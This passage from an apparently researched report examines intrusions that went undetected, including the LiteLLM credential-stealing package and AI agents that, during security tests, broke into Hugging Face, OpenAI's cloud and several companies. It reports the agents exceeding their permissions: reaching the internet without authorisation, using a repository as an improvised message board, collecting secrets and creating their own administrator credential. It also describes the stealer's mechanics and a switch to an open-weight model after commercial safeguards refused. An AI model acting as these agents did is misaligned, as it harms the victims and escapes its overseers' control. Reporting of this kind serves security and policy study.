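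The package collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it found a Kubernetes service account, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and start a pod with full privileges on every node. It could then use those pods to install a backdoor. If an AI cluster was badly configured, one researcher's routine installation of the package could have exposed the whole cluster.

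The code ran whenever Python started, but it also started Python to do its work, so each run triggered another. This bug made the number of processes grow exponentially until a FutureSearch engineer's machine crashed. The engineer investigated with an AI coding tool, and FutureSearch published its warning within about 100 minutes of the package's release.

The program was written to steal credentials, but a bug made it overload the processor far more conspicuously than most miners do. An earlier malicious version, 1.82.7, lacked the faulty file. Its code sat in another part of the package and ran only when a program loaded that part (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). FutureSearch added this version to its warning after reporting the one that crashed. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone on for longer, though other users might have spotted the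 strange file or the unfamiliar web address.

PyPI blocked the package within hours. The code was plainly written to steal credentials, but it did not show what the thieves meant to do with them. The wallets suggest that money was one motive. The keys to a company's cloud would be just as useful to a spy, and they keep working after the package is removed unless the owner replaces them.

### Intrusions by AI agents

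In 2026, AI developers' own models broke into other organizations' systems several times during security tests. The models were acting as agents, choosing and carrying out actions without a person directing each one. They did not mine cryptocurrency or demand money, so these intrusions were quiet by the definition used here.

The best documented victim is Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder ran code on one machine, took control of it, collected credentials and spread to several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the break-in early the following week through a combination of signals in its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts.

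The agents' processor use was inconspicuous, but they left more than 17,000 events in the logs. This gave the monitoring system far more evidence than a patient human who needed 50 commands would have left. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

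At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken in but did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity by the company's models before the two companies made contact, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

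OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers a technical report OpenAI released in August, describes an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a software repository as an improvised message board to help them move through the network, and decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. As at the government organization that CISA tested, the software had raised an alarm and people had judged it unimportant.

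The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, they also exploited a recently published Linux flaw in OpenAI's cloud and went on to gain administrator access to part of it. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential for itself.

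OpenAI attributes all this to the agents' attempts to complete security tests. It could reach that explanation only because it had the agents' records. An investigator who saw only Hugging Face's side, with stolen credentials, copied data and four private repositories, would have had good reason to classify the case as espionage or theft.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems. The search missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January. It had held the transcript for about seven months without discovering the intrusion.

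As with CISA's red team tests, the evidence for these cases comes from the attacker's side and doesn't depend on the victims. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the first three companies hadn't noticed the intrusions, while the Philadelphia Inquirer describes all three as undetected. Either way, three cases are too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate. One detection in three gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%, and none in three gives an upper limit of about 71%.

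More records of this kind may exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing in August. If every developer searched its test records and asked each affected company what it had noticed, the answers could give a much better estimate of how often quiet intrusions go undetected. The estimate would apply to AI agents trying to pass a test, though, and a spy would probably take more care to hide.

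### What the list of cases can support

The cases have little in common except that they came to light.

| Intrusion | How it came to light | Time until discovery | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath's cluster, 2020 | Warnings from other centres | About 10 days | Unknown |
| Kobalos, from 2019 | ESET's scan of the internet | Over a year for some victims, probably | Unknown |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Two people told a newspaper | Not reported; 15 more months until publication | Theft of technical details, for unknown use |
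| LiteLLM, 2026 | A bug crashed a computer | Under two hours | Theft of credentials, for unknown use |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The victim's monitoring | Probably days | Completing a security test |
| Companies entered by Claude, 2026 | Anthropic's search of its records | Up to about seven months | Completing a security test |

The Hugging Face intrusion is the only one of these that became public because a victim's monitoring worked as intended. The others became public through a tip, a leak, a programming error or a search by somebody outside the victim organization. This suggests that slightly worse luck could have kept several of them out of the record. BRICKSTORM, the backdoor that Mandiant found on network appliances, is among the slower cases.

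The list can't be used to estimate a rate of intrusion or a typical time to discovery, because it leaves out every intrusion that nobody found. Its entries also count different things. Kobalos is a campaign against tens of machines, LiteLLM is a package that any number of companies may have installed, and Bath is one cluster in a campaign against many.

The table is also a poor guide to which intruders are most common. No entry is a confirmed case of state espionage, and the only suspected state-linked attack among these cases is the failed phishing campaign against OpenAI. This is weak evidence that state attacks are rare, partly because Oppenheimer found that they take a different amount of time to surface than other attacks. Also, in four of the table's six entries, investigators either never learned the purpose or learned it only because the attacker's own developer explained it.

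### Stolen weights and the duty to report them

None of these cases includes a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. Paganini (2026), summarizing a Google report for the news site Security Affairs in February, wrote that state-backed groups had not breached frontier models, the most capable ones. Google had instead blocked attempts to imitate its models by collecting large numbers of their answers, which doesn't require an intrusion. Google knows most about its own models. The lack of publicly reported thefts from other developers is more reassuring if those developers would have to report one.

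Most older laws on data breaches protect people's personal information, which model weights and research notes may not contain. Bath's security manager confirmed that the university didn't need to notify anyone under European data protection rules. OpenAI's executives said they stayed silent in 2023 partly because no customer data was involved.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, so it may not cover a copied file that nobody has yet misused. The accompanying Code of Practice explicitly lists the exfiltration of model weights among serious cybersecurity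 breaches, and asks developers for a first report within five days of becoming aware of one. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The reports go to the AI Office, so the public may not hear of a theft even if the developer complies.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers few thefts of model weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. That clause would not cover a foreign government copying a model and studying it in private. The clause on loss of control of a model has the same condition, so it wouldn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face either. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests.

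The closest federal rule was written for investors. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Attorney General can delay disclosure on national security grounds. The theft of a flagship model would probably be material, but the theft of a training method from a chat forum might not be. The rule does not cover privately owned developers.

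A developer that had signed the European code would therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft of weights that caused no visible harm, and a listed company would have to tell the public if it judged the theft material. SB 53 would not require a report. Officials can also ask questions once they know of an incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios.

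All of these duties start with discovery. The companies that hadn't noticed Claude in their systems had nothing to report until Anthropic told them.
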